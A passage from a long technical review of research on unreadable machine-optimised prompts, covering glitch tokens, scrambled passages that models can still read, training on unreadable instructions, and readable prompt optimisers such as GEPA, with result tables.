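| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27 | 92 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The exception is OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model in the table trained to follow instructions. Its unreadable prompts had few spare tokens, although its ordinary prompts had plenty. Perhaps this model was harder to steer with the search, so a prompt succeeded only if nearly every token helped. It's hard to know from one model and 104 prompts. This gap matters because most people now use instruction-trained models that are much larger than any in the table. All the unreadable prompts also came from one search algorithm.

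Still, the control experiment removes most of the support for a separate language, at least on the base models. The models process ordinary English in much the same way as unreadable prompts, which look foreign because they have unneeded tokens, a dominant last token and loosely connected keywords.

### One replacement or ten thousand

These findings seem to conflict with Melamed and colleagues' earlier experiment, where replacing almost any of an evil twin's first six tokens with a special token for unknown text changed the answers. In the newer experiment, most tokens had substitutes that worked just as well.

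A token can affect the continuation and still be replaceable. The average token had 303 working substitutes out of 10,000, so a substitute picked at random would leave the continuation unchanged only about 3% of the time. For a token with 15 working substitutes, the figure is 0.15%. Trying a single random replacement will therefore nearly always change the continuation, even though trying all 10,000 would usually turn up a working substitute.

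The two teams also measured different things. Melamed and colleagues used KL divergence, which changes with any shift in the probabilities of the answers. Rakotonirina and colleagues generated text by taking the model's most likely token at each step, then checked whether the text was the same. A replacement that lowers the right token's probability from 60% to 50% changes the KL divergence, but it doesn't change the text if that token is still the most likely.

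None of this explains why the twins generally suffered more than ordinary prompts, since both kinds received the same replacement.

### Activity inside the network

Edits could affect two prompts in the same way even if the prompts rely on different parts of a model. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared what happens inside the network. All three later worked on the editing experiments with Rakotonirina.

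They used two models from Meta's OPT family, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the factual questions earlier researchers had used with AutoPrompt. They compared human prompts, five-token AutoPrompt strings and soft prompts of five vectors, leaving out any with an accuracy of 10% or less. On the larger model, average accuracy was 28.8% for human prompts, 46.1% for AutoPrompt strings and 58.0% for soft prompts. Average perplexity was about 30,000 for the AutoPrompt strings and about 400 for the human prompts.

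The string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", placed after the name of a place, beat a sensible English prompt on questions about continents. It contains one of the possible answers, so it may have worked partly by making that answer more likely, as many of AutoPrompt's fact prompts do.

Each layer of these models contains thousands of units that produce a number for every token they process. Kervadec and colleagues counted a unit as active for a prompt if its number was above zero for more than a fifth of the subjects they inserted, such as place names. To measure the overlap between two prompts, they divided the number of units active for both by the number active for at least one. If one prompt activates units 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another activates 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six units, so the overlap is 33%.

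Prompts of the same type had an average overlap of 33% to 66%, while prompts of different types had only 13% to 26%. A simple classifier could also use the activity in any single layer to distinguish any two types, even on kinds of facts it hadn't seen in training. Kervadec and colleagues suggested that the models had accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural language.

To find out what this pathway might respond to, they looked for units that were typically active for one type of prompt, inactive for the others, and strongly affected the output. They then checked which words in Wikipedia activated these units most. The units typical of human prompts responded to words like "why", "does" and "really". In the smaller model, the units typical of AutoPrompt strings often responded to programming terms like "iterator" and "json". They tentatively concluded that only human prompts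 use a truly linguistic circuit.

For hard prompts, that conclusion is based on only four units in each model, although looser criteria that included more units gave similar results. In the larger model, the AutoPrompt units also responded to many more ordinary words, and the overlap between types tended to be higher. If this trend continued, the two pathways might largely merge in much larger models, but two model sizes are too few to tell.

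Some of the difference probably comes from the words themselves. Among prompts of the same type, those with more similar embeddings had more similar activity, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.89. An AutoPrompt string that contains scraps of code will activate units that respond to code. Kervadec and colleagues didn't compare machine-made prompts with other unusual text, such as real code, misspelt English or random tokens, and they would need to do so to show that a pathway is specific to machine-made prompts.

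They did find that the classifiers generally had more trouble telling AutoPrompt strings from human prompts than from soft prompts. In this respect, the unreadable strings of real tokens were closer to English than to soft prompts, which are vectors that people can't type. They also repeated the searches on three untrained copies of the larger model, where the AutoPrompt strings scored 0% in nearly all cases. So the effect depends on something that models learn, though this could just be English.

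### Influential tokens and rare tokens

For their 2025 follow-up, Melamed and colleagues used 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on simple children's stories, with a tokenizer that never splits words. The unreadable prompts for this model consist entirely of whole words but are still nonsense. For example, the twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." starts with "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". Word fragments therefore can't be the main reason such prompts look strange.

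Their deletion test measures a token's influence by the KL divergence that removing it causes. In the sentence about Tom, the final full stop scored 14.80, "Tom" scored 7.65 and "played" scored 2.13. In its twin, the full stop scored 16.23 and the next highest token, "Bee", scored only 2.75. The twin also contains "Tom", but the name isn't among its three most influential tokens.

Full stops score high because the model starts a new sentence after one, but may first continue the old sentence if the full stop is missing. This changes the probabilities of nearly everything that follows, whether or not the earlier words make sense. The result agrees with what Rakotonirina and colleagues found about the last token, although it comes from a different measure and mostly different models.

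Melamed and colleagues had the training text for their own model and for Pythia-1.4B, so they could also check how common the tokens were. The twins contained rarer tokens than the ordinary prompts, and their tokens were more evenly distributed. The team measured evenness with normalised entropy, which is 1 when every token occurs equally often and lower when a few tokens dominate. On Pythia, it was 0.93 for the twins and 0.80 for the ordinary prompts.

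English has a low value because words like "the" and "of" occur constantly. Nothing in the search favors that pattern. Its candidates come from the whole vocabulary, most of which is fairly rare, so we should expect rare tokens even if they have no special effect on the model. Melamed and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that rare tokens might have such an effect, because the model has had little training on them and they may give the search a stronger signal.

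### Glitch tokens

The idea comes from an earlier discovery about tokens that models handle badly. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe odd entries in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 shared, which they noticed while developing their own method for finding optimised prompts. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat it, ChatGPT replied "distribute", and when they asked it to repeat " TheNitromeFan", it replied "182". An older version of GPT-3 responded to some of these tokens with evasions or insults.

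These are now known as glitch tokens. The usual explanation is that developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, often from different text. A string may be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own entry but rarely appear in the model's training text, so training has few chances to adjust the token's vector. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) therefore calls such tokens under-trained, or untrained if they never appeared in training.

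A chatbot can reliably treat a word that means nothing to people as "distribute" because it has learned too little about the word, rather than because it has a secret language. Such meanings don't always last. In an extreme case of model brittleness, ChatGPT first repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers" and a couple of weeks later as "406".

Newer models still have the problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. On average, 14.9% of tokens failed at least one test. Counting any failure is a far broader definition than the original one, since a model that miscounts a token's characters may otherwise handle it well. In a more serious example, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but described "fortawesome", a single token, as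 a game about building forts.

Tang and colleagues then replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same characters, without changing the models. This fixed 85.1% of the failures. In those cases, the models could handle the string, and the failure came from one poorly trained entry in the table of vectors.

Unreadable prompts don't depend on glitch tokens, though some may contain them. In the editing experiments, all the substitutes that worked were among the 10,000 most common tokens. Choi and colleagues had already found that RLPrompt works without the least likely tokens.

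### Telling prompts apart from their activations

Melamed and colleagues also compared how their models represent ordinary and unreadable prompts internally. At each layer, they took the vector at the last position and found the features (individual numbers in the vector) whose averages differed most between the two kinds of prompt. Classifiers that used only a few of these features could tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy.

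The same method did little better than guessing at separating ordinary prompts from other ordinary prompts, as it should. But it also did little better than guessing at separating them from randomly generated prompts. This is surprising, because random text should be at least as easy to recognise as text that produces the same answers as English. It is hard to say what the classifiers were detecting, though it probably wasn't just that the prompts were nonsense.

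Melamed and colleagues next tested more directly whether unreadable prompts use a separate pathway. If these prompts depended on their own set of features, disabling those features should have disrupted the model's predictions for them and mostly spared its predictions for ordinary prompts. The researchers expected roughly this result, since unreadable prompts had seemed more fragile in earlier studies. They set the most distinctive features to zero, one layer at a time, and checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

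Disabling these features did more damage than disabling random ones but, contrary to their expectation, it hurt both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers. The exceptions were mainly in the first and last layers of some models. So the features that best distinguish unreadable prompts aren't used for unreadable prompts alone.

This doesn't rule out a separate pathway. The method picks features whose average values differ by a large amount, and these may be features that have large values in general and matter for any text. The method also would not detect a pathway made up of many small differences.

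Finally, they compared the two kinds of prompt layer by layer. At each layer, they converted the last position's vector into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the final one, and computed the KL divergence between the twin's probabilities and the original's. In instruction-trained models, the probabilities started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. In models without instruction training, they tended to differ more from the start but also converged at the end.

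The convergence in the final layers is partly a result of how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept only twins whose answers were reasonably close to the original's, so the two had to converge by the end. The path through the middle layers is more informative because the search didn't favour any particular path.

### Do different activations mean a different language?

In these experiments, unreadable prompts produced clearly different activity but similar output. Any two prompts produce different activity, even two English sentences that differ by a comma, so the difference alone doesn't show that the model has a separate language. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in the standard type of language model, two different prompts almost certainly never give exactly the same vector at the last position.

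Their proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on an infinitely thin set of parameter values, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero everywhere, because for any two prompts they describe parameters that make the vectors differ. A model starts training from random parameters, which have zero chance of falling in the thin set, and they also show that ordinary training steps can't move the parameters into it. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

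*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument to the model's output probabilities. If we ignore rounding errors, an unreadable prompt can therefore produce nearly the same output probabilities as an ordinary one, but never exactly the same.

Different activations alone are therefore not evidence of a language. The differences would have to be of the right size and kind, and the proof doesn't address either. Kervadec and colleagues found large differences, which need further explanation, but unusual vocabulary might explain them.

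Real languages give a better idea of what to look for. A model can answer the same question in French and in English, and some of its internal features respond to only one of the two languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) supports the common view that the early layers turn each language into shared representations of meaning, the middle layers work with these, and the late layers turn the result back into the right language. On this view, two languages should be most alike in the middle layers. In instruction-trained models, evil twins were least like their original prompts in those layers, although the two measurements are too different for a firm comparison.

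Researchers also disagree about where language-specific features are. The 2025 study found most of them in the middle to late layers of a small Llama model. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that most studies find them in the first and last layers, but it concludes that they are "Everywhere". Researchers have not agreed on an internal sign of a language that we could look for when a model processes unreadable prompts.

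Without such a sign, a useful next step would be to run the activation experiments on four kinds of prompt that produce the same output: an English sentence, its French translation, the English sentence with 61% of its tokens deleted, and an unreadable prompt. If the unreadable prompt and the shortened English one produced similar activations, the case for a separate pathway would be weak.

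## Scrambled passages that models can still answer questions about

Researchers can test whether a model understands an unreadable string by asking it questions about the string, though they can't yet tell from the network's activity. If the string describes a company that doesn't exist, the model can learn what the company did only from the string. Duan and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with scrambled versions of short English passages. They call the scrambled strings "unnatural languages".

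### Searching for a string that models can translate back

The search starts from a readable passage. The program shuffles the words, inserts exclamation marks at random places, and then swaps tokens one at a time. It is looking for a string that makes models write out the original passage when asked to translate the string into natural language. Each candidate gets this score:

score(string) = sum over models of log P(original passage | string, request to translate)

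Duan and colleagues used two chat models from 2023, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give the passage favours strings that work on both. Suppose one string gives the passage a probability of 0.5 on Mistral and 0.01 on Vicuna, and another gives it 0.1 on both. Their scores are −5.3 and −4.6, so the program ranks the second string higher, although it works less well on Mistral.

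The search works much like Greedy Coordinate Gradient, except that it uses gradients from both models to choose swaps. In each round, the program uses Mistral's gradients to make a batch of candidates that each differ from the current string by one token, then converts them back into plain text. It does the same with Vicuna, whose tokenizer may split the string differently. It then scores all the candidates on both models and keeps the best one.

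One of the passages was "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The search turned it into a string that begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly . seastar collectedthe" and continues with "one !5 ! 14' starfish with", scraps of code, "Carly" and "arms".

This unreadable string still contains all twelve different words and numbers from the passage, but it no longer shows which number belongs to which animal. To find the total number of arms, a model has to calculate 7 × 5 + 14 = 49 rather than, say, 7 × 14 + 5 = 103. Knowing that starfish usually have five arms helps it choose the right calculation.

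When Duan and colleagues asked for translations of their finished strings, the translation matched the original exactly for 56% of the passages in one dataset and 66% in the other.

### What the search adds to a plain shuffle

The first dataset contained 100 invented facts written by GPT-3.5, such as "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". The questions were in normal English, such as which company launched the initiative or what EcoGardens launched. A model could answer many of these just by picking out the only name in the string. Duan and colleagues therefore added 100 easy arithmetic stories like the one about starfish, for which recognising words isn't enough.

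They tested the two models used in the search and five others. The table shows the share of correct answers with the shuffle that the search started from, the finished string, and the readable passage:

| Model | Facts, shuffle | Facts, finished string | Facts, readable | Stories, shuffle | Stories, finished string | Stories, readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in the search) | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
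| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Average of the five models not used in the search | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

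Models already score 0.54 when given the passage's own words in random order with some exclamation marks. Without this baseline, a score of 0.80 would look like almost full understanding of gibberish. The shuffle is the right control because it contains everything a model could learn from the words alone. The search also started from it, so any gain over the shuffle must come from what the search changed.

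That gain is 26 points on the facts and 27 on the stories. All five new models improved on both datasets, so the search did more than exploit quirks of Mistral and Vicuna. This is better evidence of usable content in the scrambled passages than an unchanged label or a higher score on film reviews.

NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from the university where several of the researchers work, calls the models' understanding of language "alien". It gives the models' accuracy on the arithmetic stories as about 61.6%, but that figure is the share of their normal accuracy they kept (0.54 divided by 0.88). The article describes the strings as completely unintelligible to humans, though Duan and colleagues didn't ask people to answer the questions. Given a string containing "EcoGardenslaz", "launched" and "initiative", many people could probably work out which company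 had launched something.

The search could have improved on the shuffle in two ways. It may have found odd tokens that indicate how the words fit together, which would be something like a hidden grammar. Or it may have put some of the words back in a helpful order. In the string for a passage about the share price of a company called GoldMine, "The", "stock" and "price" appear in their original order, and "GM" comes shortly before "Inc.", though a single example could be luck. To test whether the odd tokens matter, researchers could delete everything from the finished strings except the original words, without reordering them, and ask the questions again. If the scores stayed the same, the odd tokens would be unnecessary.

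Duan and colleagues tried something similar, but their test doesn't settle the question because it can delete numbers that the model needs. They kept the 30%, 50% or 70% of a passage's tokens that most influenced the model, in their original order. Even with 70% of the tokens, Llama-3-70B answered only 24% of the arithmetic questions, compared with 75% for the finished strings. But the 70% version of the starfish passage, for example, has lost the 14, so nobody could calculate the total from it.

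In a more informative experiment, they ran the search without the original words, neither starting from them nor allowing them as replacements. They describe the results as "significantly sub-optimal" and acknowledge that their strings are not completely unnatural. A real private vocabulary should be able to express "starfish" without using that word. This search did not find substitutes that worked nearly as well, though a better search might.

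### Filtering noise and restoring order

Duan and colleagues explain their results as a two-step process. Models first filter out the irrelevant tokens, then use the question to help infer how the remaining words belong together.

The evidence for filtering is fairly good. The researchers deleted each token in turn and measured how far each deletion moved Llama-3-8B's final vector. Tokens from the original passage generally had more influence than tokens the search had added. This is consistent with the keywords and fillers that Rakotonirina and colleagues found in shorter prompts.

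They offer three weaker kinds of evidence that models restore the order. One compares the model's vectors for the readable and scrambled versions as it processes the question. In three examples, the vectors became more alike as the model processed more of the question. But the same question followed both versions, so we would expect some convergence even if the model had understood nothing. An unrelated passage followed by the same question would have been a useful control.

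The researchers also converted vectors from the middle of the network into words. For the cleaned-up string "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", the result ended in "receives a salary", which is closer to normal English. But a language model predicts the next words, so it is likely to produce "a salary" after "receives" whether or not it is rearranging anything.

Finally, they trained a small program to read grammatical structure from Llama-3-8B's vectors for ordinary sentences, then applied it to a scrambled one. Part of the resulting diagram linked "EcoGardens", "initiative" and "launched" sensibly. But this is one example, the researchers chose which part to highlight, and the program produces a diagram for any string.

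A model may not need to restore the order of scrambled text to understand it. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled 3,543 four-character fixed expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, then asked twelve models to put the characters back in order and explain each expression. The models often gave a suitable explanation but the wrong order. When they answered without reasoning first, none restored more than about 31% of the expressions. DeepSeek-V3.2 restored 20% this way and 62% when it reasoned step by step. The meaning of a fixed expression is easier to guess, though, because a few familiar characters may be enough to recognise it.

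### A shared code or better readers?

On the arithmetic stories, Llama-3-70B scored 0.75 with the strings, compared with 0.42 for Mistral and 0.20 for Vicuna. Part of this difference is because Llama-3-70B is better at arithmetic, but it also kept 75% of its normal accuracy, while Mistral kept 49% and Vicuna 32%. This is evidence against the strings being a code fitted to Mistral and Vicuna, because those two models should then have done best.

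Llama-3-70B was also the best at answering questions about the plain shuffles, which no search had optimised. Across all seven models, scores on the shuffled stories and the finished strings correlate at about 0.9. GPT-4o, although generally a capable model, did worse than Llama-3-70B on both. The simplest explanation is that some models are better at making sense of noisy English.

Results on the invented facts suggest that the strings also work especially well on the search models. Mistral and Vicuna scored 0.93 and 0.86, while the slightly larger Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored 0.63 and 0.65. But this advantage depends on the format. Duan and colleagues repeated the test as a conversation in which the model received the string, replied "OK, got it", and only then saw the question. Llama-3-8B's score rose to 0.84, close to Vicuna's 0.90, while Gemma-2-9B reached only 0.70.

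Earlier work had shown that strong models can read badly damaged text without any search. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters within every word of recent news items, so that "Jon Rahm won the" became "oJn amRh wno het". When asked to restore the sentences, GPT-4 removed 95% of the errors, measured in single-letter edits. Weaker models of the time did much worse when the first and last letters also moved. GPT-4's success isn't evidence of a secret language, because the text was ordinary English with its letters rearranged.

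Newer models can get a lot out of shuffled words too. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models solve competition maths problems, shuffled all the words of their written reasoning, and gave it back to them with a request for the answer:

| Model | Original reasoning (%) | Words shuffled (%) | Random words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 | 77.7 | 0.0 |
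| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 | 62.2 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 2.7 |

The random words came from the same reasoning, sampled according to how often each occurred. This task is easier than the starfish story because the reasoning usually contains the answer and the model only has to find it. When the answer was a computer program, whose parts must be in the right order, OLMo's score fell from 55.9% to 0.3%. Shuffling pieces of words instead of whole words also ruined the maths scores. So models can do without word order when the words themselves give the answer, but not when the answer depends on how the words fit together.

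The closest test of unreadable passages on 2026 models uses text that models wrote themselves. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress long texts freely, with no need to keep them readable for people. The models mixed abbreviations, symbols, emojis and words from several languages. University students answered questions less accurately from the compressed texts than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

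Zhu and colleagues then had each of six models answer questions from the others' compressed texts. Another model often answered more questions correctly than the model that wrote the text, which shouldn't happen if each model uses a private code. Kimi answered 68.7% of the questions correctly from its own compressed stories, while Gemini answered 77.1% from the same ones. With Qwen's text, Qwen scored 74.3% and Gemini 85.5%. With DeepSeek's, DeepSeek scored 78.5% and Gemini 88.3%. Gemini also had the highest score on the original stories, but only by two to four points, so most of its lead came from reading compressed text better.

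Larger models don't always read compressed texts better. When Zhu and colleagues gave Gemini's compressed texts to five Qwen models, a model with 27 billion parameters lost 10.8 points compared with the original texts, and one with 397 billion lost 14.0. Gemini chose the symbols and abbreviations in these texts to convey the meaning, whereas Duan and colleagues made their strings with a search that tested random swaps. The results show that newer models can read each other's shorthand, but we still don't know how well these models would read strings made by Duan's method.

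### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from unreadable text. They used LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with good answers that researchers use to train base models to follow instructions. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, made an unreadable version of each, and left the answers in normal English. They trained one copy of each model on the unreadable instructions and another on the shortened readable ones.

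GPT-4o compared answers to new instructions in readable English from two copies of each model, one trained on unreadable instructions and the other on English ones. The copy trained on unreadable instructions won 49.8% of the comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% means the two copies did equally well. At first sight, the models seem to have learned about as much from the unreadable instructions as from the English ones.

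To check whether the instructions mattered at all, the researchers trained further copies with random tokens in place of each instruction, or with no instruction. They compared all the copies on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers:

| Model and type of question | Readable instructions (%) | Unreadable instructions (%) | Random tokens (%) | No instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
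| Llama-3-8B, multiple choice | 54.5 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, free answers | 58.3 | 55.4 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, multiple choice | 60.7 | 62.3 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, free answers | 61.6 | 60.3 | 48.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, multiple choice | 72.1 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, free answers | 80.9 | 79.9 | 63.1 | 66.2 |

On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did best after training with no instructions, so its score with unreadable instructions can't show whether it understood them. With Llama-3-70B, random or missing instructions lowered the score by 9 to 18 points, while unreadable ones lowered it by only 1 or 2, so in this case the unreadable instructions preserved something useful.

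The "no instructions" control comes from Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's answers without the matching instructions. The resulting model followed new instructions nearly as well as a copy trained on both, winning 43.3% of comparisons between the two. Before this training, Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons with that copy.

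Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to what the model had learned before the extra training. Even then, Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's real answer a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction about 80% of the time. It didn't produce such answers, because it gave other kinds of text a higher probability still. Training on answers makes answers more likely, and the model uses what it had already learned to match them to instructions.

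Much less specific changes also partly worked. After training only on poems, Llama-2-7B won about 23% of comparisons. It won 24.4% without any training when the researchers added three simple rules. These rules gradually made the answer more likely to end, discouraged repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words. Training on chess games, however, left it at 2.1%.

A model can learn to follow instructions from data that contains almost no information about them. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, readable instructions added only about seven points (from 43% to 50%). That small gap makes it hard to measure how much of an instruction's meaning a model gets from an unreadable version. The instructions seem to have mattered more in Duan and colleagues' setup, where they report that their unreadable instructions beat both controls by a large margin in GPT-4o's comparisons.

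An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated the answers-only training on newer models, including Gemma-2-9B. Trained this way, Gemma-2-9B won 40.0% of comparisons on average over three datasets, compared with 47.1% when Duan and colleagues trained it on unreadable instructions. The two teams trained and judged their models differently, so the seven-point gap is only a rough guide. An and colleagues also found that instructions helped most on requests with several detailed requirements, where Gemma-2-9B met 79% of the requirements after normal training and 74% after training on answers alone. Requests like these would be a better test of what models learn from unreadable instructions.

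Duan and colleagues' last training experiment tested whether practice makes models better at reading the strings. They made unreadable versions of 1,333 maths problems for training and 654 for testing. Four models trained on the unreadable problems solved 31.8% of the unreadable test problems on average. The average was 20.6% after training on the readable versions, 14.5% after training with the problems left out, and 11.9% after training with random tokens. The researchers concluded that the strings contain patterns of their own that models can learn. But the models may have become better at reading scrambled English in general, since practice with any noisy text might teach a model to ignore stray symbols and put words back together. The researchers did not check this by training a model on plain shuffles, a control from their first experiment.

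## What this means for controlling models with learned prompts

In 2025 and 2026, the main methods for learning prompts usually have a language model propose instructions in plain English, test them and revise them. The results rarely look like the scrambled passages in the last section. Even when a prompt is readable, we still need to check whether it is stable and whether its words explain what it does.

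### How GEPA learns a prompt

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that several studies from 2026 test or extend. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) identifies two main predecessors, both from 2023. In ProTeGi, a model criticises a prompt based on its failures. In OPRO, a model sees earlier instructions ranked by score and suggests a new one. GEPA relies on written criticism, but it keeps several promising prompts instead of only the best one.

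One of its tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one document. The system searches with the original question, summarises what it finds, and then writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that last step was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA improves such a prompt as follows:

1. It sets aside some of the training examples for comparing prompts, and scores the starting prompt on them.
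2. It picks a prompt from the pool of those found so far.
3. It runs this prompt on a small batch of other training examples (three by default) and records the model's reasoning, its outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
4. It shows all this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. It runs the new prompt on the same batch. If the score hasn't improved, it discards the prompt. Otherwise, it scores the prompt on all the comparison examples and adds it to the pool.
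6. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison examples.

In step 2, GEPA favours prompts that do best on at least one example. Suppose prompt A solves the first three of four comparison examples, B solves only the fourth, and C solves the first two. GEPA drops C because A solves everything C does and more. It then picks A three times out of four and B once, in proportion to the number of examples each is best on. A search that always revised the prompt with the best average would never return to B, although B may contain advice that A lacks. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the prompt with the best average.

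The one-line prompt for the second search query grew into a page of advice. It instructs the model to look for what the first search missed and not to rephrase the question. In one of its examples, the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

With GPT-4.1 Mini, the HotpotQA score rose from 38.0 to 69.0, and the average over six tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.2. With Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning, which changed that model's weights, reached 48.9 after 24,000 trial runs per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Reinforcement learning still beat GEPA on one set of competition maths problems, by 38.0 to 32.0.

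### What the learned instructions add

Agrawal and colleagues started from minimal prompts and compared GEPA with other algorithms, so their results don't tell us whether a person could have written something as good. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, added a handwritten prompt to the comparison. They also tested SkillOpt, a newer method that makes small edits to a separate document of advice and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. Their two models reason before answering. The HotpotQA scores measure how well the words of the answer match the correct ones, this time with the documents already supplied, and the MATH-500 scores are percentages of competition problems solved:

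| Prompt | HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line starting prompt | 81.5 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| GEPA | 80.9 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| SkillOpt | 75.3 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Handwritten | 79.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 |

On maths, GEPA beat the handwritten prompt by 3.6 points on both models. On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt, and for Qwen the search returned that same prompt.

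The search history for DeepSeek suggests that its maths gain came mostly from rules about how to present an answer. The first useful revision told the model to output only a boxed answer and to prefer exact values to decimals. The second added a rule for writing multiple-choice answers and some reminders about the subject. The share of answers in a format the scorer could read rose from 90.4% to 94.0%, and DeepSeek probably didn't become much better at maths. Qwen may be different, because its score on intermediate algebra rose from 63.5% to 92.3%, though that covers only 52 problems.

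*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple example of the same effect. A model correctly answered 91 to a word problem but mentioned the number 10 at the end of its reply. The scorer marked the reply wrong because it took the last number as the answer. The learned prompt included an instruction to make the final answer stand out at the end, and the scorer then marked the same answer right.

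Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether an optimiser of this general kind learns from individual mistakes. They told it that wrong answers were correct. On science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operations, the prompts it learned for Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not do significantly worse than prompts learned from the true answers. Melcer and colleagues think optimisation mostly supplies general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid concluding "unknown". An optimiser can produce that advice even with a wrong answer key.

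*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes a method that sorts a model's mistakes into categories and adds advice on each category to the original prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini, the method beat earlier prompt optimisers on average.

### Why practice moved away from unreadable prompts

One reason is that AutoPrompt and Greedy Coordinate Gradient need a model's gradients, which companies don't provide for their closed models. RLPrompt doesn't need gradients, but it uses the probabilities of label words and can try up to 192,000 prompts. GEPA needs only the model's text and a score, and its search on MATH-500 with DeepSeek took 445 attempts, each at a single problem.

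Models have also become better at following instructions. GPT-2 could make little use of a page of instructions, so a search could improve results more by finding odd tokens that happened to shift its probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that with newer models, readable instructions combined with examples usually beat RLPrompt's strings.

The third reason is how the search proposes candidates. Nando Tezoh and colleagues had argued that searches produce gibberish because they treat every string as equally plausible. Using a language model to write the candidates avoids this problem, because it rarely proposes gibberish. RLPrompt performed worse when its five tokens had to be fluent, but GEPA can use hundreds of words. On MATH-500, GEPA's longer prompt raised Qwen's average input from about 163 tokens to 1,414. Although Qwen's replies became shorter, its total token use still rose by 63%.

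People can also check a readable prompt for mistakes. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, SkillOpt accepted only one edit, an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers. The answers became longer and matched the expected ones less well, so the score fell by 6.2 points. Anyone who knew that the scoring favored short answers could have spotted the problem by reading the edit, but not if the prompt had been unreadable.

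### Rewording and reformatting a readable prompt

Readable prompts have long been considered brittle too. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues measured the effect of formatting changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. According to *The Wording Effect* (2026), their work showed that formatting alone can change a model's accuracy by tens of points.

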